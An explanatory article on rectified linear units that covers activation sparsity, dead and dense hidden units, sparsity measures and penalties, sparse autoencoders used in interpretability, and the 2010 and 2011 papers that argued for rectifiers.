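# Rectified linear units, natural activation sparsity and dead hidden units

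## What rectified, sparse, dead and dense mean

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a component of artificial neural networks that outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The zero is exact, so on any given example some units in a layer usually contribute nothing. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) counts this as an advantage, because it gives a network a sparse representation (one in which only some units are active) with almost no extra effort. A drawback is that the training procedure gets no signal about how to change a unit while it outputs zero, so a unit that outputs zero on every example may stay that way permanently.

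Both effects also appear in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study what goes on inside language models and other large networks. Some units never switch on, and others are on so often that it is hard to tell what they stand for. There are only a few terms for describing this, and most come from ordinary neural networks.

### Hidden units and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The units between the input and the output are hidden units. Ng, in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, traces the name to the fact that the training data do not contain their values. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z:

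z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a fixed activation function f and outputs its activation, a = f(z). For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3 has a pre-activation of 0.5 − 2 + 0.3 = −1.2, so a ReLU outputs 0. If the bias were 2, the pre-activation and the ReLU's output would both be 0.5.

Training consists of finding good weights and biases. A loss function L measures how wrong the output is, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

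w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a weight wⱼ of a hidden unit, the derivative on one example is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂wⱼ = (∂L/∂a) · f′(z) · xⱼ

The first factor is the effect of the unit's output on the loss, the second is the slope of the activation function at z, and the third is the input that the weight multiplies. If the slope is zero, the product is zero, and that example does not change the weight.

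The slope therefore matters as much as the output. The usual choices compare as follows.

| Function | Formula | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 | at most 0.25, near 0 for large positive or negative z |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | between −1 and 1 | at most 1, near 0 for large positive or negative z |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 or more | 1 above zero, 0 below zero |

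The ReLU has a corner at z = 0, so it has no derivative there. D2L's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, follows the usual convention of taking the derivative at that point to be 0.

The table also shows why researchers moved away from the sigmoid in hidden layers. Each layer of sigmoid units multiplies the training signal travelling back through it by at most 0.25, so ten layers reduce the signal to at most about one millionth of its original size, leaving aside the effect of the weights. This is the vanishing gradient problem. An active ReLU multiplies the signal by 1. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, point out that gradients therefore do not vanish along paths of active units, however deep the network. They also note that gradient descent will not adjust the weights of a unit that never activates, which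 is a drawback of ReLUs.

### Why only the ReLU gives exact zeros

A sigmoid unit's output gets close to zero but never reaches it. The output is about 0.007 at z = −5 and about 0.00005 at z = −10. A tanh unit outputs zero only at z = 0. Ng treats a sigmoid unit as inactive when its output is near 0, and a tanh unit when its output is near −1. A ReLU outputs exactly zero for every z ≤ 0.

An inactive ReLU adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, whereas an inactive tanh unit still adds roughly minus its outgoing weight. We can measure the sparsity of ReLU units by counting zeros, but for tanh units we have to pick a cut-off, and the result depends on that choice. Maas and colleagues counted a tanh unit as off when its output was −0.95 or lower, which corresponds to a pre-activation of about −1.8 or lower.

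### Exact sparsity, activation frequency and dispersion

The exact sparsity of a layer is the share of its activations, across all units and examples, that are exactly zero. The activation frequency of a unit is the share of examples on which its activation is above zero. In a ReLU layer, exact sparsity equals one minus the average activation frequency. This average doesn't show how evenly the activity is spread over the units, so a third quantity, dispersion, measures that.

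The table below shows two layers of four units, each given the same four inputs. A 1 stands for any positive activation.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation frequency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

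Each code has eight zeros in sixteen places, so both have an exact sparsity of 50%. Each also has two active units on every input. In code A, every unit is on for two inputs, and the pattern of active units identifies the input. In code B, the pattern never changes. Units B1 and B2 are dense, meaning very often on (here always), and B3 and B4 are dead, meaning never on. Code B therefore works like a layer of two linear units, with the other two unused. This difference matters throughout the subject because a layer reported as "50% sparse" could have either kind of code.

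Maas and colleagues make the same point by comparing activation frequencies of [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25]. They measure dispersion as the standard deviation of activation frequencies across units, which is 0 when all units are active equally often. Code A scores 0 and code B scores 0.5.

That measure does not show whether units fire on the same inputs. Suppose all four units fired on inputs 1 and 2 and none fired on inputs 3 and 4. Every activation frequency would still be 0.5 and the standard deviation would still be 0, even though the units would have identical on/off patterns. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016), an analysis of an algorithm for learning sparse features, avoids this problem by listing separate requirements. Population sparsity means that only a few features describe each example. Lifetime sparsity means that each feature is active on only a few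 examples. High dispersal means that all features have about the same level of activation. The layer in this example lacks population sparsity because all four units fire on inputs 1 and 2.

Neuroscientists have an index that they can apply in either direction. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, a study of models of a motion-sensitive brain area, uses this version:

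s = (1 − (Σr)² / (N · Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N)

For population sparseness, r runs over N units' responses to one stimulus, and for lifetime sparseness, it runs over one unit's responses to N stimuli. A value of 0 means that all N responses are equally strong, and 1 means that only one response is nonzero. Codes A and B both have a population sparseness of about 0.67 on every input. Lifetime sparseness is also about 0.67 for every unit in code A, but in code B it is 0 for the dense units and undefined for the dead ones, where the formula divides zero by zero. If undefined values are dropped before averaging, the average leaves out the dead units.

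Maas and colleagues use "lifetime sparsity" to mean average activation frequency, so in their paper a sparse layer has low lifetime sparsity.

### Sparsity penalties

Zeros in a ReLU layer can arise without anyone aiming for them. An explicit sparsity penalty is a deliberate addition to the loss:

total loss = error + λ · S(a)

The constant λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. With an L1 penalty, S is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. With an L0 penalty, S is the number of nonzero activations, which is also called L0. For the activations (3, 0, 0.1, 0), L1 is 3.1 and L0 is 2. Halving every activation lowers L1 to 1.55 but leaves L0 at 2.

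This example shows the main weakness of each penalty. The L1 penalty reduces every active unit's activation, including those that should be strongly active, and this underestimate is called shrinkage. The L0 penalty doesn't shrink activations, but a tiny change in a weight rarely changes the count of active units, so the penalty's slope is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the weights.

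A penalty does not by itself produce exact zeros. Ng describes one for sigmoid units that pulls each unit's average activation, ρ̂, towards a small target ρ such as 0.05:

ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

The units in earlier penalised networks had activations that were mostly near zero but never exactly zero. Glorot and colleagues contrasted these small activations with the rectifier's "real zeros" when they argued for the latter.

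Unlike L1 and L0, Ng's penalty applies to each unit separately and grows without limit as a unit's average approaches 0 or 1. With a target of 0.5, the penalty would be zero for code A and enormous for code B. L1 and L0 add up activity over the whole layer, so both codes get the same score if their active units are equally strong. A network can therefore satisfy an L1 or L0 penalty with a mixture of dense and dead units.

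### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. The task is trivial unless something stops the network from copying. In one of Ng's examples, the input is an image of 100 pixels and the hidden layer has only 50 units, so the network has to compress the image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have as many hidden units as inputs, or more, but only a few may be active at once. Ng trained one with 100 hidden units on small patches of natural images, and the units learned to detect edges at different positions and angles.

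The SAEs used in interpretability take their input from inside another network. The input x is a vector of n activations, for instance those of one layer of a language model as it processes one token (a word or piece of a word). In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder and decoder are:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder produces M numbers, most of them zero, with M much larger than n. The M hidden units are called latents, or features in many papers. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of the original activations, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is a sum of a few dictionary directions, each scaled by the value of its latent, plus a constant b_dec. The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂, usually with a sparsity penalty on f(x). Some versions also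 subtract b_dec from x before encoding.

Interpretability researchers train SAEs because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers hope that each SAE latent will instead correspond to one recognisable thing, which they can then monitor or alter.

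One proposed cause of such mixed neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are present at once, which is also why a sparse code may be able to separate the features.

Bricken and colleagues tried to make the extra dictionary unnecessary by training sparser networks, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed unrelated things. They explain the result with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on one feature only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. They therefore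 left the language model as it was and trained SAEs on its activations. The layer they studied had 512 neurons, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

How well SAEs work is still an open question. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and stress that good reconstruction with few latents does not show that an SAE has found the structure the model uses. A latent can help steer a model even when the explanation of what it does there is wrong.

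SAEs differ mainly in the encoder function σ:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation, and an L1 penalty supplies the extra sparsity.
- TopK keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each example and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU passes a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold θ, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise outputs zero.

Given pre-activations of (2, 0.4, 0.1, −1), ReLU returns (2, 0.4, 0.1, 0), TopK with k = 1 returns (2, 0, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.3 returns (2, 0.4, 0, 0). If the 0.1 is noise, a ReLU encoder can remove it by lowering the biases by 0.3, but the output is then (1.7, 0.1, 0, 0). Both remaining values are too small, which is shrinkage again, caused here by a negative bias. The JumpReLU threshold has the same zero-slope problem as the L0 penalty, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with an approximate gradient.

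### Counting dead and dense latents

Nobody can run an SAE on every possible text, so a latent is dead only relative to a sample. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, uses 100,000 tokens and considers it satisfactory if about 10% of latents are inactive. A latent that fires at random, on average once in a million tokens, has about a 90% chance of looking dead in the shorter sample and less than one chance in 20,000 in the longer one. Death rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the samples match.

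*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, counted dead latents over one million samples. In two TopK variants with few active latents per example, many of the latents counted as dead do fire occasionally, but too rarely to be detected in that many samples.

A latent is usually called dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this threshold, as does *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), and *Llama Scope* aims to keep such latents below 2% of the total. The threshold makes sense only for large dictionaries, since all four units of code A would also count as dense. In a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64, latents activate on at most 0.8% of tokens on average, so a latent that activates on 10% of tokens is active roughly thirteen times as often as the average one.

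Code B is extreme, but real SAEs can come close to it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that when a network's activations contain a large constant offset, most latents are either always on or never on at the start of training.

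## The 2010 case for rectified units: one unit standing for many binary ones

Rectified units came into common use in machine learning around 2010. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) started from a type of network whose hidden units are either on or off. They wanted a hidden unit that could carry more information than a yes or no, and the rectified unit's exact zeros were a by-product. They showed that a rectified unit behaves much like a large group of on/off units with the same weights.

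The function was much older. Alston Householder used it in 1941 in a mathematical model of nerve fibres. Fukushima used it in *Neocognitron* (1980), a layered network for recognising visual patterns. *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit* (Hahnloser, Sarpeshkar and colleagues, 2000) proposed that the cortex combines a digital choice of which neurons are active with an analogue response from those neurons. Hahnloser and Seung, in *Permitted and Forbidden Sets in Symmetric Threshold-Linear Networks*, then worked out which groups of rectified neurons can be active together in a network with feedback. Jarrett and colleagues (2009) found that several rectifying functions, including max(0, x), improved recognition in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Nair and Hinton added a probabilistic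 interpretation of the function.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a two-layer network that learns the probability distribution of its training data. The visible units hold an example, such as the pixels of an image, and the hidden units act as feature detectors. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions, and there are no connections within a layer. In the basic version all units are binary. Each joint state of the two layers has an energy,

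E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

and a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ, so low-energy states are the likely ones. Given an image v, hidden unit j turns on with probability σ(bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function. The sigmoid therefore sets a probability here, and the output is still 0 or 1.

The usual training method is contrastive divergence. The hidden units respond to a training image, the visible units reconstruct the image from the hidden states, and the hidden units respond again to the reconstruction. Each weight then changes by

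Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩recon)

where ε is the learning rate and the two averages are how often units i and j are on together for the data and for the reconstructions. This requires no labels. In 2010 the main use of RBMs was pre-training: researchers trained one RBM on the data and another on the first one's hidden activities, then fine-tuned the whole stack on labelled examples by gradient descent.

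A binary hidden unit can convey at most one bit per image. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, values this limit because it helps to prevent overfitting, but it also means that a single unit cannot represent how strongly a feature is present. More units can make up for this. According to *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025), a review of the theory, a binary RBM can approximate any distribution if its hidden layer is large enough. The advantage of richer units is therefore that a model needs fewer of them.

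### From one binary unit to infinitely many

Suppose a hidden unit detects an edge and should also represent how bright the edge is. A binary RBM could learn several copies of the detector and represent brightness by the number of active copies, but each copy would need its own weights. Teh and Hinton (2001) had avoided these extra weights with the binomial unit, in which N copies share their weights and bias. Each copy turns on with probability p, so the number of active copies has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). For small p, the mean grows exponentially with the total input, which makes learning less stable. As p approaches 1, the mean levels off at N. Nair and Hinton tried binomial units and found them no better than binary ones.

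Nair and Hinton kept the shared weights and bias but gave each copy a different fixed offset: −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on without end. The copies then turn on roughly one after another as the total input x rises. The result is a stepped sigmoid unit, and its expected output is

σ(x − 0.5) + σ(x − 1.5) + σ(x − 2.5) + … ≈ log(1 + eˣ)

The approximation works because the area under the sigmoid curve to the left of x is exactly log(1 + eˣ). The sum estimates that area with strips of width 1, measuring the height of each strip at its midpoint. At x = 2, the first eight terms are 0.818, 0.622, 0.378, 0.182, 0.076, 0.029, 0.011 and 0.004, which add up to 2.120. The remaining terms bring the total to 2.123, and log(1 + e²) is 2.127. The match is similar at other values:

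| x | Sum over the copies | log(1 + eˣ) | max(0, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.123 | 2.127 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.006 | 5.007 | 5 |

The function log(1 + eˣ), or softplus, is a smooth version of the rectifier, and the two differ most at x = 0.

The number of active copies is random, with a variance of about σ(x). A copy that is active with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), which is also the slope of its sigmoid. The variances therefore add up to roughly the slope of softplus, which is σ(x). A unit produces almost no noise when x is far below zero, and the variance never rises much above 1 however large x becomes.

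Sampling the number of active copies correctly means computing many sigmoids. Nair and Hinton replaced it with a faster approximation that need not be a whole number:

h = max(0, x + N(0, σ(x)))

Here N(0, σ(x)) is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ(x). Nair and Hinton call this a noisy rectified linear unit, or NReLU. In a guide published the same year, Hinton sets the variance of the noise to 1. For classification, he and Nair drop the noise and use max(0, x). The rectified unit has no more parameters than a single binary unit. With 2,048 input pixels, for example, it has 2,048 weights and one bias, whereas ten separate binary detectors would have 20,490 parameters.

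A rectified unit is guaranteed to output zero for negative inputs only when the noise is removed. A stepped sigmoid unit often has no active copies, but its expected output is positive for every x. The slope of that expected output is also positive everywhere. At x = −3 it is about 0.05, while the ReLU's slope is exactly 0. The simplification that reduces computation therefore also makes dead units possible.

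It also weakens the link to probability theory. An RBM needs an energy function that defines a valid distribution, and rectified units don't always provide one. Hinton notes that if both layers are rectified and a weight between them exceeds 1, the energy has no lower bound, although training may still work with a low learning rate. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Monotonic Activation Functions* (Ravanbakhsh, Póczos and colleagues, 2016) builds RBMs from smooth monotonic activation functions. Citing that work, *Annealing Gaussian into ReLU* (2016) restricts valid models of this kind to strictly increasing activation functions. That excludes the ReLU, so the paper uses a variant with a small slope for negative inputs.

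Another solution is to draw the hidden value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with its negative part cut off. Its most likely value is still max(0, x), but its mean increases with x everywhere. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020) connects the argument from copied units to this model. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) compares ReLU hidden units with linear, step and exponential ones. These problems matter less for pre-training, where the RBM only has to supply useful starting weights, than for modeling the data accurately.

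### Intensity equivariance

Nair and Hinton's second argument concerns brightness. If every pixel value in an image doubles, every pre-activation in a layer without biases doubles too. Positive pre-activations stay positive and negative ones stay negative, so the same units are active as before, each with twice the output. For any α > 0,

R(αx) = αR(x)

where R is the output of the layer. Nair and Hinton call this intensity equivariance. It holds through any number of layers, provided that the units have no biases and no noise. Binary units lack this property.

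The rule fails in a network with biases, where a change in brightness alone can change which units output zero. For example, a unit with a weighted input of 2 and a bias of −3 has a pre-activation of −1, so it is off. Doubling every pixel intensity raises the weighted input to 4 and the pre-activation to 1, which turns the unit on.

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues' lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, compare the property to the way a convolutional network's representation of an object moves when the object moves in the image. They add that R(a + b) generally differs from R(a) + R(b), so a rectified layer is still nonlinear.

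Nair and Hinton used the property to compare photographs of faces. Their network turns each photograph into a list of hidden activities and compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. Scaling the brightness of either photograph scales all the activities in its list equally, which leaves the angle and therefore the decision unchanged. Dividing each image by its total brightness would not work as well, because a bright spot in the background would then alter the features of the face.

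### Many linear models with shared weights

A rectified layer is a linear function of its input as long as the set of active units stays fixed, and a different set gives a different linear function. Each unit without a bias divides the input space in two with a plane through the origin, and it is active on one side only. Two units with two inputs divide the input space into four regions, one for each on/off pattern. N units can produce 2ᴺ regions if the input has enough dimensions. Three units with only two inputs produce six regions, because three lines through a point cut a plane into six pieces, so two of the eight patterns never occur.

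Nair and Hinton compare this with a mixture model, which describes data by assigning each example to one of a set of components. If a mixture needs 100 components for images of single digits, it needs 10,000 for images of two independent digits side by side. A rectified layer can cover the pairs by using one group of units for each digit, so the number of units only doubles. The linear functions also meet at the boundaries, because a unit switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero, so the modelled probability has no sudden jumps.

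The number of possible regions is a poor guide to what a trained network uses. All the linear functions depend on the same weights, so they cannot vary independently. In deep networks, the maximum number of on/off patterns grows exponentially with depth, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the average number at the start of training is far smaller. In its experiments, the number of patterns also stayed low throughout training, even on memorisation tasks, where more regions would have been useful.

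*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a way to initialize networks with exponentially many linear regions. On simple test problems, these networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than conventionally trained networks of the same size. The 2010 picture is therefore right about what rectified networks can represent, but ordinary training does not seem to take full advantage of that capacity.

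### Results on toys and faces

Nair and Hinton compared rectified and binary units on Jittered-Cluttered NORB, a dataset of toys photographed against cluttered backgrounds. The task is to classify each example as a human, animal, car, plane, truck or no central object. Each example consists of two greyscale views from slightly different positions, which Nair and Hinton reduced from 108 × 108 to 32 × 32 pixels. The training set had 291,600 images, and the test set had 58,320 images of toys that did not appear in the training set.

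They set aside part of the training set to choose the network size. More units always helped, so they settled on the largest sizes they had tried, 4,000 units in the first hidden layer and 2,000 in the second. Pre-training ran for 300 passes through the data per layer, and fine-tuning on the labels followed. The test errors were:

| Hidden layers | Pre-training | Rectified units | Binary units |
|---|---|---|---|
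| One | None | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| One | Yes | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Two | None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Two | First layer only | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Two | Both layers | 15.2% | 18.8% |

Rectified units had lower error rates in every comparison, and a single rectified layer without pre-training had a lower error rate than every binary network. With one hidden layer and no pre-training, the gap between rectified and binary units was 5.2 percentage points, or about 3,000 test images. That is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, but the images show only 25 different toys, and Nair and Hinton give one error rate per network without reporting how much it would vary between training runs.

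The gaps are largest without pre-training. In that case the network never acts as an RBM, so the derivation from copied binary units cannot by itself explain the advantage. A likely reason is that gradients flow better through active rectified units. Pre-training may have started the binary networks at a point where weak gradients did less harm. It still lowered the rectified networks' errors here, but Glorot and colleagues later reached an error of 16.4% without it, using layers of the same sizes.

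Networks with either type of unit did much worse than the best methods of the time. Nair and Hinton cite an error rate of 5.9% for a convolutional network combined with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. They note that their networks used much smaller images and had no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours.

The second test used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The network had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and nobody in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs. Nair and Hinton kept only the centre of each photograph, because people can reach about 94% accuracy even with the centre masked, presumably from clues in the surroundings. They also removed the hidden biases to make the network exactly intensity equivariant.

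With pre-training, accuracy was 80.7% for rectified units and 77.8% for binary units, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.1 points. Without pre-training, it was 79.3% and 77.7%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.7 points. Nair and Hinton considered the variation too large for firm conclusions. The face experiment is therefore weak evidence for rectified units. It also doesn't show whether intensity equivariance helped, because it did not compare networks with and without biases.

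### How often the units were active

Nair and Hinton also measured the activation frequencies of the 4,000 hidden units in the RBM they trained on the toy images. They found no always-active units, which would have been purely linear. The histogram had three peaks:

- Near 0.2 were units that respond to edges.
- Between 0.4 and 0.5 was a smaller peak, mostly of units with more global patterns of weights.
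- Near 0.6 were "point" filters, which copy individual pixels.

The RBM trained on faces had only one peak and almost no point filters, so the pattern depends on the data as well as on the activation function.

Under the later 10% convention for sparse autoencoders, the units at all three peaks would count as dense. Nair and Hinton note that no units were always active but do not say how many were never active.

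Their case for rectified units is based on expressiveness. Each unit carries more information, the units behave sensibly when brightness changes, and a few parameters give many linear models. Sparsity is not part of their case. Hinton treats it separately in the guide, as something to impose on binary hidden units with a penalty. He recommends that each unit be active with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, because rarely active units are usually easier to interpret and sometimes improve classification. He also suggests using the penalty to revive units that are never active and restrain units that are always active. For that purpose alone he suggests a target of 0.5, and he admits that the name "sparsity target" then makes no sense.

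## The 2011 argument that rectifier networks are naturally sparse

Nair and Hinton treated the zeros of a rectified unit as a by-product. A year later, Glorot and colleagues argued that the zeros were an advantage, because brains work with very few neurons active at a time and there are mathematical reasons to expect sparse codes to be useful. Rectifiers produce such codes, with about half of the units outputting exactly zero at initialization, and the network can still learn as long as some units in each layer stay active.

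"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" tested the idea on images and text, and the networks did well. The main experiments also used an explicit sparsity penalty, which makes it hard to tell how much of that success came from sparsity and how much of the sparsity came from the rectifier.

### Sparse activity in the brain

Glorot and colleagues argue that rectifiers resemble biological neurons more closely than the older activation functions do. A sigmoid unit with small weights outputs about ½, so every neuron in a new network fires at half its maximum rate. A tanh unit starts near 0, which is better for training, but if an input pattern excites it strongly, the opposite pattern produces an equally strong negative output. Biological neurons lack this symmetry, as do rectifiers, which output 0 for the opposite pattern. Glorot and colleagues also cite a published estimate that only 1 to 4%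 of the brain's neurons are active at the same time.

That figure comes from a calculation about energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) worked out how much energy a human cortical neuron uses for each spike, or electrical pulse, and estimated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If an active neuron fires 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds and all the others are silent, this average allows one neuron in 312 to be active at a time. For strongly stimulated visual cortex, Lennie's estimate is between 1 in 25 and 1 in 63. The range of 1 to 4% comes from a separate model of what share of active neurons would represent 100 to 1,000 different things using the least energy.

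Other estimates are much higher. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which Glorot and his co-authors also cite, used rodent data to predict codes with up to 15% of neurons active at once. A later simulation study, *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, estimates that energy use is lowest when 30 to 40% of neurons are active.

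The share of neurons active "at the same time" also depends on how long a window that phrase covers. In *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) start from an average of about one spike per second and conclude that the brain is roughly 99.9% silent in any given millisecond. A neuron that fires at random at that rate has an 18% chance of spiking at least once in 200 milliseconds, so the brain would be only 82% silent over that window. A ReLU layer produces one set of numbers per example and has no time window, so it is unclear which figure to compare it with.

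Even a reliable figure would not show that artificial networks should be sparse. The brain uses energy for every spike, whereas most artificial networks, as Zhou and colleagues point out, carry out every multiplication whether or not it is needed. Some neuroscientists also doubt that sparse coding is as good for brains as their colleagues assume. In *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, Spanne and Jörntell (2015) argue that its advantages come with trade-offs, above all a lower capacity for generalization, and that the experimental support for it is questionable.

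A footnote in the 2011 paper also weakens the biological argument. Glorot and colleagues tried two other activation functions, and both generalized worse than the ones in their main results. One was a rescaled version of the leaky integrate-and-fire curve, a common model of how a neuron's firing rate depends on its input current. It is closer to biology than the ReLU. The other, max(tanh(z), 0), outputs zero for the same pre-activations as the ReLU and differs only in levelling off at 1. Biological realism and exact zeros are therefore not enough to explain the ReLU's results, and its straight line above zero probably matters too.

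### The advantages of a sparse code

The mathematical part of the case lists four advantages of sparsity, one of which is that a sparse code may disentangle the causes of variation in the data. In a dense code, almost any change in the input changes almost every number. If a code is sparse and also robust to small changes, roughly the same few units stay active when the input changes a little. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that robustness, because a small change in the input can easily switch off a unit with a pre-activation of 0.01, however few other units are active.

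Another advantage is that the number of active units can vary with the input. A long restaurant review contains more information than a short one, and a ReLU layer can use more active units to represent it. TopK autoencoders lack this flexibility because their number of active latents is fixed.

Sparse codes are also supposed to make classes easier to separate. The final layer of a classifier can only draw flat boundaries, and some problems defeat it. Suppose the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other. No straight line separates them. Now add the ReLU unit

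h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is active only for (1, 1). The quantity x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals 0 for both members of the first class and 1 for both members of the second, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them. However, a tanh unit with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 would also make the classes separable, and it outputs no zeros for these inputs. What the problem needed was an extra nonlinear dimension. Glorot and colleagues themselves attribute the benefit to the high-dimensional space in which a sparse code represents information, and a tanh layer of the same width has just as many dimensions.

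Finally, a sparse code can still represent many patterns. If exactly one of 100 on/off units is active, there are 100 possible patterns. With five active there are about 75 million, and with fifty active about 10²⁹. Sparse codes fall between the one-active and half-active cases, and the paper warns that forcing too much sparsity on a network of fixed size reduces its capacity.

The 2011 experiments do not test these four advantages separately. Later results cast doubt on the general idea that sparser is better. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) describes earlier work by Pretorius and colleagues on batch normalization, which gives each unit's pre-activations a standard mean and spread. They found that networks trained with it had less sparse representations and tended to generalize better.

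Xu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolution Network*, set out to test whether sparsity explains the ReLU's success. They replaced it with leaky ReLUs, which divide negative pre-activations by a constant a instead of setting them to zero. With a = 100 the leak is tiny, and with a = 5.5 it is substantial. They used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a set of plankton images. Lower numbers are better:

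| Activation function | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 test error | Plankton validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12.45% | 42.90% | 0.773 |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 100 | 12.66% | 42.05% | 0.760 |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 5.5 | 11.20% | 40.42% | 0.739 |

The very leaky unit performed best each time. On CIFAR-10 it correctly classified 125 more of the 10,000 test images than the ReLU did. The slightly leaky unit differed from the ReLU by only 21 images, which could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that their findings go against the belief that sparsity is the key to the ReLU's performance. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of sparsity from that of gradients, because a leak removes the zeros and lets gradients through at the same time. Sparsity might have some benefit that the better gradients outweigh, but a network does not need exact zeros to do well on these tasks.

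### Why about half of the units start at zero

Glorot and colleagues state without a derivation that about 50% of hidden outputs are zero after random initialization. The reason is a symmetry. Suppose that every bias is zero and that the distribution of the random weights is symmetric, so that a weight vector w is exactly as likely as its opposite −w. For a fixed input x, the pre-activation is z = w · x, and swapping w for −w changes its sign. Therefore

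P(z > 0) = P(z < 0)

If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and the input x is not all zeros, z is exactly 0 with probability zero, so it is positive or negative with probability ½ each. On average, half of the layer's units therefore output zero on x. In a layer of 1,000 units with independent weights, the share of zeros on one input has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points.

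The argument doesn't depend on the data or on the exact distribution of the weights. It also applies to deeper layers, with the activations of the layer below in place of x, as long as at least one of those activations is above zero.

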